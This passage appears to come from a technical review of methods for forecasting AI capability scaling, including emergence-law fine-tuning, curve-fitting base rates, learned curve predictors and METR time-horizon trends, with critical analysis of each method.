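They tested the procedure on MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian. Depending on the benchmark, their cutoff was about 3 × 10^22, 6 × 10^22 or 2 × 10^23 FLOPs of training compute (1.5, 1.8 or 2.3 on their scale, the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10^21 FLOPs). Each cutoff is close to where the overall score begins to climb, so the procedure mainly forecasts the course of a rise that is about to start.

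Wu and Lo also fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the overall results, and report that Slice-and-Sandwich captured the rise better. The sigmoid is a weak baseline because nearly flat data barely constrain where its climb begins or how high it goes. The comparison supports the idea that the overall curve was not enough, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the early data and how much from the choice of polynomials.

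### How much depends on the polynomials

A made-up example shows why that choice matters. Suppose that a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and that four models, each ten times the scale of the one before, get these scores:

| Model | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 14% | 25% |
| 3 | 36% | 14% | 25% |
| 4 | 33% | 17% | 25% |

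A quadratic, which can turn once, fits the scores on each half of the test to within 0.5 percentage points, and a cubic, which can turn twice, fits them exactly. The next table shows each curve's predictions for three larger models, averaged across the two halves to give a score for the whole test.

| Curves fitted | Model 5 | Model 6 | Model 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type for both halves | 25% | 25% | 25% |
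| Cubic for easy, quadratic for hard | 27.6% | 33.9% | 45.5% |
| Quadratic for easy, cubic for hard | 22.4% | 16.1% | 4.5% |

The same four models can therefore yield a forecast of a plateau, a rise or a collapse. The first row follows from a general property of ordinary least squares. Fitting the same type of polynomial to both halves and averaging the results always gives the same forecast as fitting that polynomial to the average. Splitting the questions changes the forecast only if the forecaster fits different types of curve to the two halves, and that choice needs a good reason.

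Wu and Lo's reason comes partly from the data they were trying to predict. They say the degrees of their polynomials reflect how the curves behave past the cutoff. Someone working before the rise would not have known that performance on the easy questions would improve steadily after its dip. A forecaster could take that expectation from a different benchmark, but would then be using information from other curves.

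The cutoffs raise the same problem. Wu and Lo set them by hand, and placing a cutoff just before a rise is much easier when the rise is already on the plot. The procedure failed on MMLU with an earlier cutoff. This resembles the addition experiment, where the fitted points had to reach the break before the formula could predict the rest.

Grouping questions by difficulty can also leak later results into the prediction. Researchers judge a question's difficulty from how models do on it, and if those models include ones past the cutoff, a question may count as easy because larger models can answer it. The easy group's score is then more likely to rise later simply because of how the researchers chose the questions. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) avoids this by grouping questions using only small models' results, not the target model's.

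Slice-and-Sandwich supplements the overall curve with the same models' results on individual questions, measured as probabilities, and with an expectation about the shape of the curve for each group of questions. It is not purely extrapolative under the definition used here, but it comes close because it needs no other tasks or further training. A fair test would fix the groups, polynomials and cutoff in advance, then forecast a benchmark on which every existing model still scores at chance.

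### Moving the rise to smaller models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used models that still scored near chance to forecast few-shot performance, where a model sees a handful of solved examples in its prompt but gets no further training. When they fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of the task, the rise began in weaker models. With more fine-tuning data, it began in even weaker ones. By measuring how the rise shifted with the amount of data, they could estimate where it would begin with almost no fine-tuning data.

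They measured scale by pretraining loss, L, so a lower L means a stronger model. To give the rise a definite starting point, they described performance with a bent line:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Performance stays at B until the loss falls to E, the point of emergence, and then rises at a rate set by A. The next formula, which they call an emergence law, describes how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

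E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

They fit both formulas together, then set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt. For example, with made-up values of k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.8, and natural logarithms, the rise starts at a loss of 2.53 with 5,000 examples, 2.19 with 500 and 1.83 with five. The five-example value is the forecast for few-shot use.

This method also extrapolates, but over the amount of fine-tuning data rather than model size. The few-shot curve is flat, so it gives no trend to extend towards larger models, whereas the point of emergence moves visibly as that amount changes. The smallest usable sets often had a few hundred examples, though, far more than the handful in a prompt.

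### Four tests with known answers

The main experiments used OpenLLaMA, a series of openly available language models with checkpoints saved at different stages of training. Snell and colleagues fitted the emergence law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, a test of everyday reasoning called CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. For MMLU and CommonsenseQA, they confirmed that the few-shot plateau remained under a continuous metric.

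For each task, they fine-tuned each of six to nine checkpoints on the full training set and on smaller random samples of it, two of each size. When fitting the law, they gave more weight to the smaller samples, which are closer to the few-shot case.

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence. Nats are the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. They also left out the latest checkpoints to see how early they could make a forecast. The table shows the size of the error in nats and the greatest lead time at which a forecast succeeded. Lead time is the compute used to train the first checkpoint past the rise, divided by the compute used to train the strongest checkpoint in the fit.

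| Latest checkpoints left out | MMLU | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| One | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| Two | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| Three | 0.664 | 0.110 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| Four | 2.308 | 0.044 | 0.581 | 1.039 |
| **Greatest lead time** | 4.3× | 3.9× | 1.9× | 2.3× |

With all the checkpoints, the method succeeded on every task. This is an advance on fitting the overall scores, because the few-shot results it started from were close to chance. On GSM8K, three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were technically past the point of emergence but scored below 3%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 2.6%, so nobody could have recognized the rise from those scores alone.

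However, the margin for success is fairly wide compared with the short lead times. Snell and colleagues list losses of 1.675 and 1.575 for the 13- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 models. Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so the 0.1-nat difference between them corresponds to about 2.6 times as much compute. If OpenLLaMA is similar, the compute estimate in a successful forecast could be off by a factor as large as some of the lead times.

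The forecasts could also fail suddenly. Leaving out a single checkpoint raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, about four times the difference in loss between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models. Snell and colleagues calculated a range of plausible forecasts for each fit, but in this case even the fifth percentile of the errors was 0.858 nats, so a forecaster relying on that range could have been confident and badly wrong.

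The error also depended on the choice of fine-tuning examples. On CommonsenseQA, it was 1.557 nats using only one of the two random samples at each size and 0.035 using only the other. On CoLA, leaving out the three smallest sample sizes raised the error to 1.513. The most useful results were those closest to few-shot use, where fine-tuning had shifted the rise just far enough for the small models to show it.

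Hindsight is less of a problem here than for Slice-and-Sandwich, because the fits did not use the larger models' results, but it isn't entirely absent. Snell and colleagues compared several versions of the emergence law on the same four tasks, and the version with log D generally did better than one with D itself. They already knew the true answers, so the better version's results probably overstate its accuracy somewhat.

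### A forecast for an untrained model

Snell and colleagues also forecast a result they did not already know. APPS is a set of difficult programming problems, and the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning LLaMA 2 models on portions of the APPS training data, the researchers predicted that few-shot performance would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 nats lower than that of the largest model. According to a scaling law they fitted to the LLaMA 2 family, a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss.

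The forecast ranged from roughly 250 to 500 billion parameters, and another way of estimating the uncertainty widened the range to between 225 and 830 billion. The forecast remains untested, because checking it would require a larger LLaMA 2 model trained on the same data. The success of later models on programming problems doesn't show whether the forecast was right, since their training differed in many other ways.

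A more immediate use is to compare training data without training large models. OpenLLaMA has a second version, trained on a different mixture of text. The method used only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and correctly predicted that MMLU scores would start to rise at a higher loss in the second version than in the first, with loss measured on the same text for both. Both forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the loss at which scores actually started to rise.

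### What fine-tuning adds

The fine-tuning method combines extrapolation with the results of new training runs, which show how models at several levels of pretraining loss respond to different amounts of training on the task. The few-shot scores contribute very little. When Snell and colleagues left them out of the fit, the accuracy of the forecasts hardly changed.

The researchers do not know why fine-tuning moves the rise. It might bring out an ability that the model already has, or it might speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced. Neither changing the number of examples in the prompt nor training a short prefix to place in front of it had a meaningful effect on where the rise began. Even very restricted fine-tuning, which makes only simple adjustments to the model's weights, moved the rise about as far as full fine-tuning. These results suggest that the weights have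 to change, but they do not explain why the shift follows such a regular formula.

The method also requires suitable training examples and access to the model's weights. It may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents perform, because fine-tuning on a limited set of examples often does little to improve a model's general abilities. Snell and colleagues note that their lead of about four times is far smaller than the thousandfold lead OpenAI achieved in predicting GPT-4's programming score. In that case, the smaller models had already begun to improve.

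## Forty-six tasks, and forecasts learned from other curves

Wu and Lo, like Snell and colleagues, mostly tested their methods on benchmarks where scores were already known to rise after a plateau. Someone with a new task doesn't know whether its curve will bend at all. They could start with the base rate, the share of earlier curves that behaved irregularly. Some researchers also train a network on thousands of curves to learn how they tend to continue.

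### Eighteen predictable tasks out of 46

The best-known base rate comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, in which Lourie and colleagues re-analysed results from language models that Samir Gadre's team had trained at different scales and on different collections of text. Gadre's team had tested the models on 46 tasks and measured their validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. Lourie's team plotted each task's scores against this loss and sorted the tasks into six classes.

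| Class | What happens as the loss improves |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Performance rises, with little variation around the trend |
| Inverse | Performance falls |
| Nonmonotonic | Performance switches between rising and falling |
| Noisy | Performance rises, but varies greatly around the trend |
| Trendless | Performance is flat, or too scattered to show a trend |
| Breakthrough | Performance starts flat, rises abruptly and then levels off |

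Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. The other 28 fell into the remaining five classes.

The researchers sorted the tasks by eye. They also fitted a formula to each task and reported how well it matched, but they did not want the classes to depend on one formula. They argued that people could disagree about formal criteria just as they could about individual tasks. Sorting by eye is reasonable, but it makes the 39% approximate, because the line between "predictable" and "noisy" is a matter of judgement. Moving five tasks across that line would change the figure by 11 percentage points.

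Of the classes that make up the remaining 61%, only the nonmonotonic and breakthrough ones clearly involve bends, so 61% is not the share of curves that bend. A noisy curve may have no bend, and an inverse one may fall in a straight line. A trendless task might be on a plateau that it will later leave.

### Different curves from the same task

A task's class can change from one set of models to another. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Ian Magnusson and colleagues, who had trained other models on some of the same text and tested them on ten of the same tasks. The two sets of models produced clearly different curves on three of the ten.

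CommonsenseQA's curve was nonmonotonic for Gadre's models but followed a clean trend for Magnusson's. Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer options per question, which raises the score from guessing. The two teams also used different prompts and model designs, and they did not always present questions in the same format. Lourie and colleagues note that in some tests a model chooses among listed options, while in others it fills in the answer. The comparison does not show which of these differences changed the curve.

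On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend, while Gadre's improved. Lourie and colleagues attribute the difference to Magnusson's models covering too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show. The early part of a curve always covers a narrow range, so a forecaster may classify a task as trendless when the only problem is that the data stop too soon.

On the third task, MMLU, scores rose in both sets, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise were very different.

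The choice of validation text can also change which training data looks better. For CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to reach good CoQA scores sooner, but when they measured it on computer code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to be ahead.

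The CoQA scores were the same in both plots, and only the models' horizontal positions changed. They probably changed because RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so models trained on RedPajama have a lower loss on code without being better at conversation. A break in such a plot would move with the points, so anyone who says that performance on a task starts to improve rapidly at a particular loss has to specify the text used to measure that loss.

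Some irregular curves may also result from poorly tuned models. In their later work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues tried different numbers of training settings at each model size. With 4 or 16 settings, they could see no scaling law even in the loss. With 64 a rough law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. They did not repeat this test on the 46 tasks. They also say better metrics reduce the irregularity of task scores without removing it.

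### What a base rate can tell a forecaster

The 39% figure is a good reason not to assume that a new task will scale smoothly, but it is less useful as a precise probability. Even if the 46 tasks were a random sample of all tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the share of predictable tasks would run from about 26% to 54%. They are not a random sample, and the CommonsenseQA result suggests that changing the test format alone could change the share.

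A more controlled experiment gives a much more optimistic picture. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, kept the data mixture and the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. They then fitted 12 popular benchmarks with the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

Here C is training compute, A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark, and Q is accuracy. For multiple-choice tests, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a one-break BNSL. Each formula did better on six of the benchmarks.

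These results are consistent with the 39%, because the two studies tested different things. Gadre's models differed in training text as well as scale, whereas Krajewski and colleagues kept everything except scale as constant as possible. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This is sensible for forecasting a rise that has begun, but it removes the plateau, so the results do not show whether anyone could have predicted when the rise would start.

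The formula does predict one kind of inflection point. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, Q always rises fastest when it reaches 1/e, or about 37%, which is an accuracy of about 53% on a four-option test. A forecaster whose best model scores 40% on such a test could therefore calculate where the curve will stop getting steeper. But the same curve is a straight line when −log Q is plotted against compute on log-log axes, so this inflection is not a break, and the forecaster is only extending a power law.

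A forecaster can also update a base rate using the early part of the new curve. Suppose its scores are rising steadily, as all 18 predictable tasks presumably did at first. If 6 of the 28 irregular tasks also started this way (a made-up number), the chance that the new task is irregular falls from 28 in 46 (61%) to 6 in 24 (25%). The forecaster now has a better idea of whether the curve will be irregular. But estimating where it will bend would require a record of where earlier curves bent, and Lourie and colleagues classified only their shapes.

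### A network trained on artificial curves

The Bayesian approach combines these steps in a single calculation. The forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the curves that might occur, and gives more weight to the curves that agree with the data so far. The forecast is a weighted average of how those curves continue. This calculation is slow and difficult with a flexible prior, so Lee and colleagues trained a network to approximate it. They call it a prior-data fitted network because it learns from artificial data drawn from the prior.

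They produced each training example as follows:

1. Choose one of three kinds of curve: one that falls without a break, one that falls throughout but has one to three breaks, or one that falls, rises and falls again.
2. Place any breaks at random along the horizontal axis.
3. Draw a random curve for each segment. Falling segments use M3 or M4, two of the older formulas that Caballero and colleagues compared with BNSL, and rising segments use an S-shaped curve.
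4. Stretch the segments to random heights, join them end to end and add noise.
5. Cut the curve at some point, show the network the part before the cut, and train it to give high probability to the values after it.

Training the network on 1.6 million of these curves took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor. Given the early points of a real curve and a target scale, the network divides the possible values into 1,000 ranges and gives a probability for each. The median is the forecast, and the spread of the probabilities shows its uncertainty. The forecaster does not have to choose the number of breaks, because the network's forecast accounts for many possibilities at once.

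This method is almost purely extrapolative. The only measurements it uses for a forecast are earlier points on the same curve, and the prior replaces an assumed formula. But the researchers adjusted the prior by eye until the artificial curves looked like real ones. If they looked at any of the test curves while adjusting it, their results will somewhat overstate the method's accuracy.

The next table compares the network with the best of the five fixed formulas in the study. Errors are again root mean squared log errors.

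| Curves | Network's error | Best fixed formula's error | Network's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.0280 | 0.0406 (BNSL) | 0.0512 |
| Language | 0.0194 | 0.0223 (BNSL) | 0.1145 |
| Large language models | 0.0271 | 0.0410 (M4) | 0.0615 |
| Double descent | 0.0335 | 0.0468 (BNSL) | 0.0826 |

The improvement in accuracy is substantial, especially on the curves from large language models.

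The last column measures calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. For example, a 90% band should contain the true value 90% of the time. The score is the average squared gap between the stated and actual percentages, so zero is perfect, and bands that never contained the true value would score about 0.33. The network was better calibrated than a Bayesian version of BNSL on all four groups. On double descent, it scored 0.083, compared with 0.207 for BNSL.

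The network's probabilities were still quite unreliable. The square root of 0.083 is 0.29, so the stated and actual coverage typically differed by 29 percentage points. This may overstate the problem if the researchers scored each curve separately, because a forecast that misses one later point on a curve tends to miss the others too. Even so, the width of the network's bands is an unreliable guide to how far off its forecasts might be.

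The results also depended on which curves the prior included. When Lee and colleagues trained the network only on curves without breaks or rises, its error on double descent was 0.071. Adding breaks reduced the error to 0.051, and adding rises reduced it to 0.033. But adding rises increased the error on the language curves from 0.015 to 0.019, probably because those curves are simple and the network allowed for reversals that didn't occur. A prior can make forecasts worse when the new curves don't resemble the ones it includes.

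### Two unseen turns in double descent

Double descent tests whether the network can predict bends beyond the fitting window, because the error turns twice. Lee and colleagues cut the curves at different points, and the network performed very differently on the two turns.

When the data stopped during the rise, the network, unlike BNSL, predicted that the error would eventually fall again. The second turn was still in the future, so in this limited sense the network did predict a bend. But every rise in its training examples was followed by a fall, which means the predicted fall came from the prior and the early points could at most help with the timing. The network gave only a vague range for that timing, and the researchers scored its errors along the whole remaining curve without measuring how accurately it placed the turn.

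The same assumption could mislead a forecaster on other tasks. On Redefine, one of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, accuracy fell with every increase in PaLM's size. Given the error rates of the first three models, a network with this prior would probably have predicted that accuracy would eventually recover. It would have had no way to determine that the largest model would do even worse.

When the data stopped during the first descent, the network predicted that the error would keep falling and missed the rise. This happened because the researchers left out training examples in which a falling curve was about to break. If an artificial curve fell throughout, they cut it only after its last break, and if it had a rise, they cut it during the rise or later.

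Leaving out these examples makes the network's forecasts sharper, but the 90% band for a falling curve is then valid only if no new break is coming. If one falling curve in five breaks soon after the data end, the band leaves out that risk. Omitting the examples is sensible for someone who wants low average error, but a poor choice for someone worried about surprises.

### A network trained on real runs

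*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains its predictor, NeuNeu, on real curves instead of artificial ones. The curves come from the 144 training runs mentioned earlier, which Magnusson and colleagues made public. The models in those runs had between 90 million and 1 billion parameters. Each run had scores on 66 tasks at a series of checkpoints, giving 9,504 accuracy curves.

The horizontal axis here is the compute used so far in a single run. NeuNeu therefore forecasts how the rest of a run will go, which is a different problem from predicting the scores of a larger model that nobody has started to train. It has three inputs:

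- the model's accuracy on the task at each checkpoint so far;
- the amount of compute between checkpoints, and between the last one and the target;
- the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to the correct tokens in a passage of about 256,000 tokens.

The third input is there because an average loss doesn't show how loss varies across tokens. Two models can have the same average even if one predicts every token moderately well and the other predicts some very well and the rest very badly.

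NeuNeu outputs five values for the target accuracy, including a median and the two ends of an 80% band. Training produces these values by penalising errors unevenly. For the top of the band, for example, guessing too low is penalised nine times as heavily as guessing too high by the same amount, so the network learns to give a value that the true score exceeds only 10% of the time.

In the tests, NeuNeu forecast the rest of each run from its first 20%. The test runs included new random seeds and a set of training text that the researchers had excluded from NeuNeu's training data. They also included models from other families with up to 12 billion parameters, one of which used a different kind of architecture.

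NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves, the S-shaped curves that researchers often use for this purpose, had an average error of 3.56 points even though they were given the true future loss. NeuNeu's band meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score in 76.6% of comparisons, versus 63.7% for the logistic curves.

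Most of the improvement came from learning how accuracy curves continue. A version of NeuNeu without the token probabilities achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. Adding the token probabilities reduced the error further, but adding average probabilities instead did not help.

The researchers also kept 13 randomly chosen tasks out of training, and NeuNeu's error on these was slightly lower than on the tasks it was trained on. This may be only weak evidence that NeuNeu can handle new tasks, because the held-out tasks may have been similar to the training tasks. The paper's main results cover nine benchmarks plus MMLU, whose 57 subjects would bring the total to 66. If the researchers counted each subject as a task, about 11 of the 13 held-out tasks would have been MMLU subjects, and NeuNeu would have trained on more than 40 others.

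NeuNeu's accuracy also varied a great deal between benchmarks, as did the benefit of learning from thousands of other curves. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a description, its error was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for always predicting the average score from the training data. On BoolQ, its error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for the simple average.

None of these tests separates the curves that bent after the first 20% of training from those that didn't. The overall average doesn't show whether a predictor anticipates bends, because its average error can be low even if it misses every sudden rise. Suppose a predictor is off by 1 point at 95% of checkpoints and by 20 points at the other 5%, all of which come after a jump it missed. Its average error would be 1.95 points, almost the same as NeuNeu's.

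NeuNeu could in principle have learned to recognise an approaching bend, because its training data included whole runs, including the stretches just before a curve changed direction. The token probabilities might also change before the accuracy does. To check this, it would be worth taking the test runs with a late bend and comparing NeuNeu's forecasts from just before the bend with those of the version that sees only accuracy. This would need no new training runs.

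### A forecast frozen before the results

Most tests of these methods use curves that were complete before the forecast was made. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) instead published a forecast for the Marin Hero Run, the training run of a 535-billion-parameter language model, while it was still in progress. They used TabPFN, a general-purpose network that had learned to predict missing values in artificial tables. They gave it the records of other training runs as a table, without training it further.

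They froze the forecast on 25 August 2026, when the large run was 3.84% complete. The network had data from four smaller runs and five measurements from the large one. By 24 September, the large run had produced 14 more measurements and was 14.61% complete. The forecast's average error in the loss was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the project's official scaling law, which was based on the same four smaller runs.

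Without the large run's own early points, the network had only other curves as a rough guide, and its error was 0.079, worse than the official law's. Including five early points from the large run reduced the error by nearly three-quarters.

All 14 measurements fell inside the forecast's 90% band, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. If the measurements were independent, a perfectly calibrated band would contain all 14 of them 23% of the time. Neighbouring points on a loss curve are closely related, so there are far fewer than 14 independent tests.

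The forecast is a good example of how to test a method fairly, but it only tested whether the method could follow a loss curve with no known break. Li and Liu say that reliable extrapolation beyond the conditions in the training records remains a challenge. When they used small models to predict the benchmark scores of larger ones, the average error was only 1.6 points, but the network underestimated the best of the 1-billion-parameter models.

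### A wide forecast and a located bend

A forecast can give an accurate probability that a curve will bend without predicting where. Suppose that 100 earlier curves were all falling steadily at the scale where a new curve's data end. By ten times that scale, 70 of them had stayed on trend and reached an error of 20%, and 30 had broken from it and reached 5%. If the forecaster cannot tell the two groups apart, the best forecast for the new curve is a 70% chance of a 20% error and a 30% chance of a 5% error.

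This forecast would be perfectly calibrated over many similar curves, but it would be the same for every curve, so it would not help predict which ones will break or when. Good calibration is therefore not evidence that a method can locate bends.

To predict where a curve will bend, a forecaster has to give a narrow range, such as an 80% chance that the break will come between two and three times the current scale. The ranges have to differ from curve to curve and contain the break about as often as stated. Each should also be narrower than the range the forecaster would get from a list of where earlier curves broke, because otherwise the new curve's own points haven't improved the forecast.

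Lee and colleagues' network and NeuNeu both give a separate range of values for each target scale. They don't directly give the position of a break, though a forecaster could look for the scale at which these ranges start to widen or split in two. Neither paper tests whether the real break occurs at that scale.

The wide forecast can still be useful. In the example above, a laboratory that needs an error below 10% would know that a model ten times the size has a 30% chance of meeting that target, which could be enough to decide whether to train it.

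## AI progress over time: a predicted slowdown and a speed-up found afterwards

Some of the best-known forecasts of AI progress plot the best models' scores against their release dates instead of their size, data or compute. Developers change many things over time, including compute, algorithms and training methods, so a bend in the trend could come from any of these. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on its scale, and that about 0.3 of this would have happened with training compute held fixed. The range for the second figure is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5.

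Forecasters of AI progress also have only one history to fit. Caballero and colleagues could average a thousand runs of their addition network, but only a handful of record-setting AI models appear each year.

Two public disputes show how well people have located bends under these conditions. In the first, researchers fitted a curve that put the start of a slowdown in June 2025. In the second, analysts found that AI progress had sped up in 2024 but had trouble agreeing on the month.

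### Time horizons and the Epoch index

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

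According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is one half.

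Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon can keep rising as long as METR has hard enough tasks. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis.

The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same amount of improvement, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of steadily improving models would pass quickly through the easy range, and the plot would show a burst of progress caused only by the choice of tasks.

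The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one estimate of its capability, using the S-shaped formula from "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks". Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Its zero is arbitrary, so analysts compare points gained per year.

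The measures of capability and time horizon mostly agree. In the Rosetta Stone paper, a straight-line fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation between models.

### An inflection in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that had led the field on release, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

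h = γ σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

In this formula, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so according to this fit, the period of fastest growth had already passed.

The formula also sets the curve's ceiling at twice its height at the inflection, where the expression inside σ is zero and σ is one half. METR had measured OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, from July, at 109. The curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes at the inflection in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours and 20 minutes.

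The sigmoid has an inflection only when minutes are plotted on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, it bends downwards along its whole length because its percentage growth rate falls from the start. By the inflection, the doubling time is already twice what it was early on.

The sigmoid's average squared error was 27 square minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This measure gives nearly all the weight to the most recent models. Overestimating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 20% adds about 1,000 to the sum of squares, whereas overestimating GPT-2 tenfold adds less than 1. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the times, where a 20% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

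The exponential's errors are also in the opposite direction from those a slowdown would cause. An original refit to METR's published values gives nearly the same average error, and more than 90% of it comes from four models: o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The exponential was too low for all four because they had beaten the earlier trend. The sigmoid fitted these recent models better because it could climb faster before levelling off. However, it fits the early models poorly, putting GPT-4 at less than a minute when METR had measured about five minutes.

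METR had already warned against fitting this kind of curve, saying that until growth shows signs of slowing, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Similarly, fits to small runs gave very different floors for loss curves.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the fit, and METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes. With this one model added, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 500 minutes and an exponential with no ceiling fit the data about equally well, and the sigmoid's inflection moves past the end of the data.

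### What METR measured next

METR added the Opus 4.5 result to its site on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The table compares that result and later ones with the implied ceiling of 3.3 hours.

| Model | METR's result | 50% time horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | Original 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Early 2026 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) | Revised 228 |
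| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) | Revised 228 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | About 16 hours | Revised 228 |

The Opus 4.6 figures are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the Mythos Preview figure is from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

The first result was above the ceiling, but its interval was so wide that it was weak evidence. The later results were much further above it, but by then METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. These changes raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed humans on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

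The revision changed the horizons of models METR had already measured. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, o3 from 94 to 121, and an early GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5. A fair comparison therefore requires recalculating the ceiling for the new tasks. Interpolating between o3 and GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 160 minutes in June 2025, which puts the ceiling at a little over five hours. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is more than twice that, but the bottom of its interval is still just below the ceiling.

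Results near the top of the range were noisy because METR was running out of tasks that the models failed. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The result for Mythos Preview was right at that limit, about three times the restated ceiling. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

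Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain the whole gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis of its earlier tasks, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Dividing 16 hours by 2.3 gives about 7, still above the restated ceiling. So the levelling-off that the sigmoid implied did not happen on METR's measure.

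Other kinds of work give much lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its coding agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. By that standard, the 50% horizon was a few hours. METR's November report also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The long horizons in the table come from tasks with checkable answers, the same kind that Ge and colleagues had fitted.

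The seven-month exponential missed too, in the same direction as the sigmoid. Extended to early May 2026, the refitted line reaches about 4 hours. Raising this by 55%, the largest increase that the revised tasks gave any model METR re-measured, brings it only to about 6, far below the result for Mythos Preview. METR's own estimates of the doubling time had been getting shorter depending on where the fit began:

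| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

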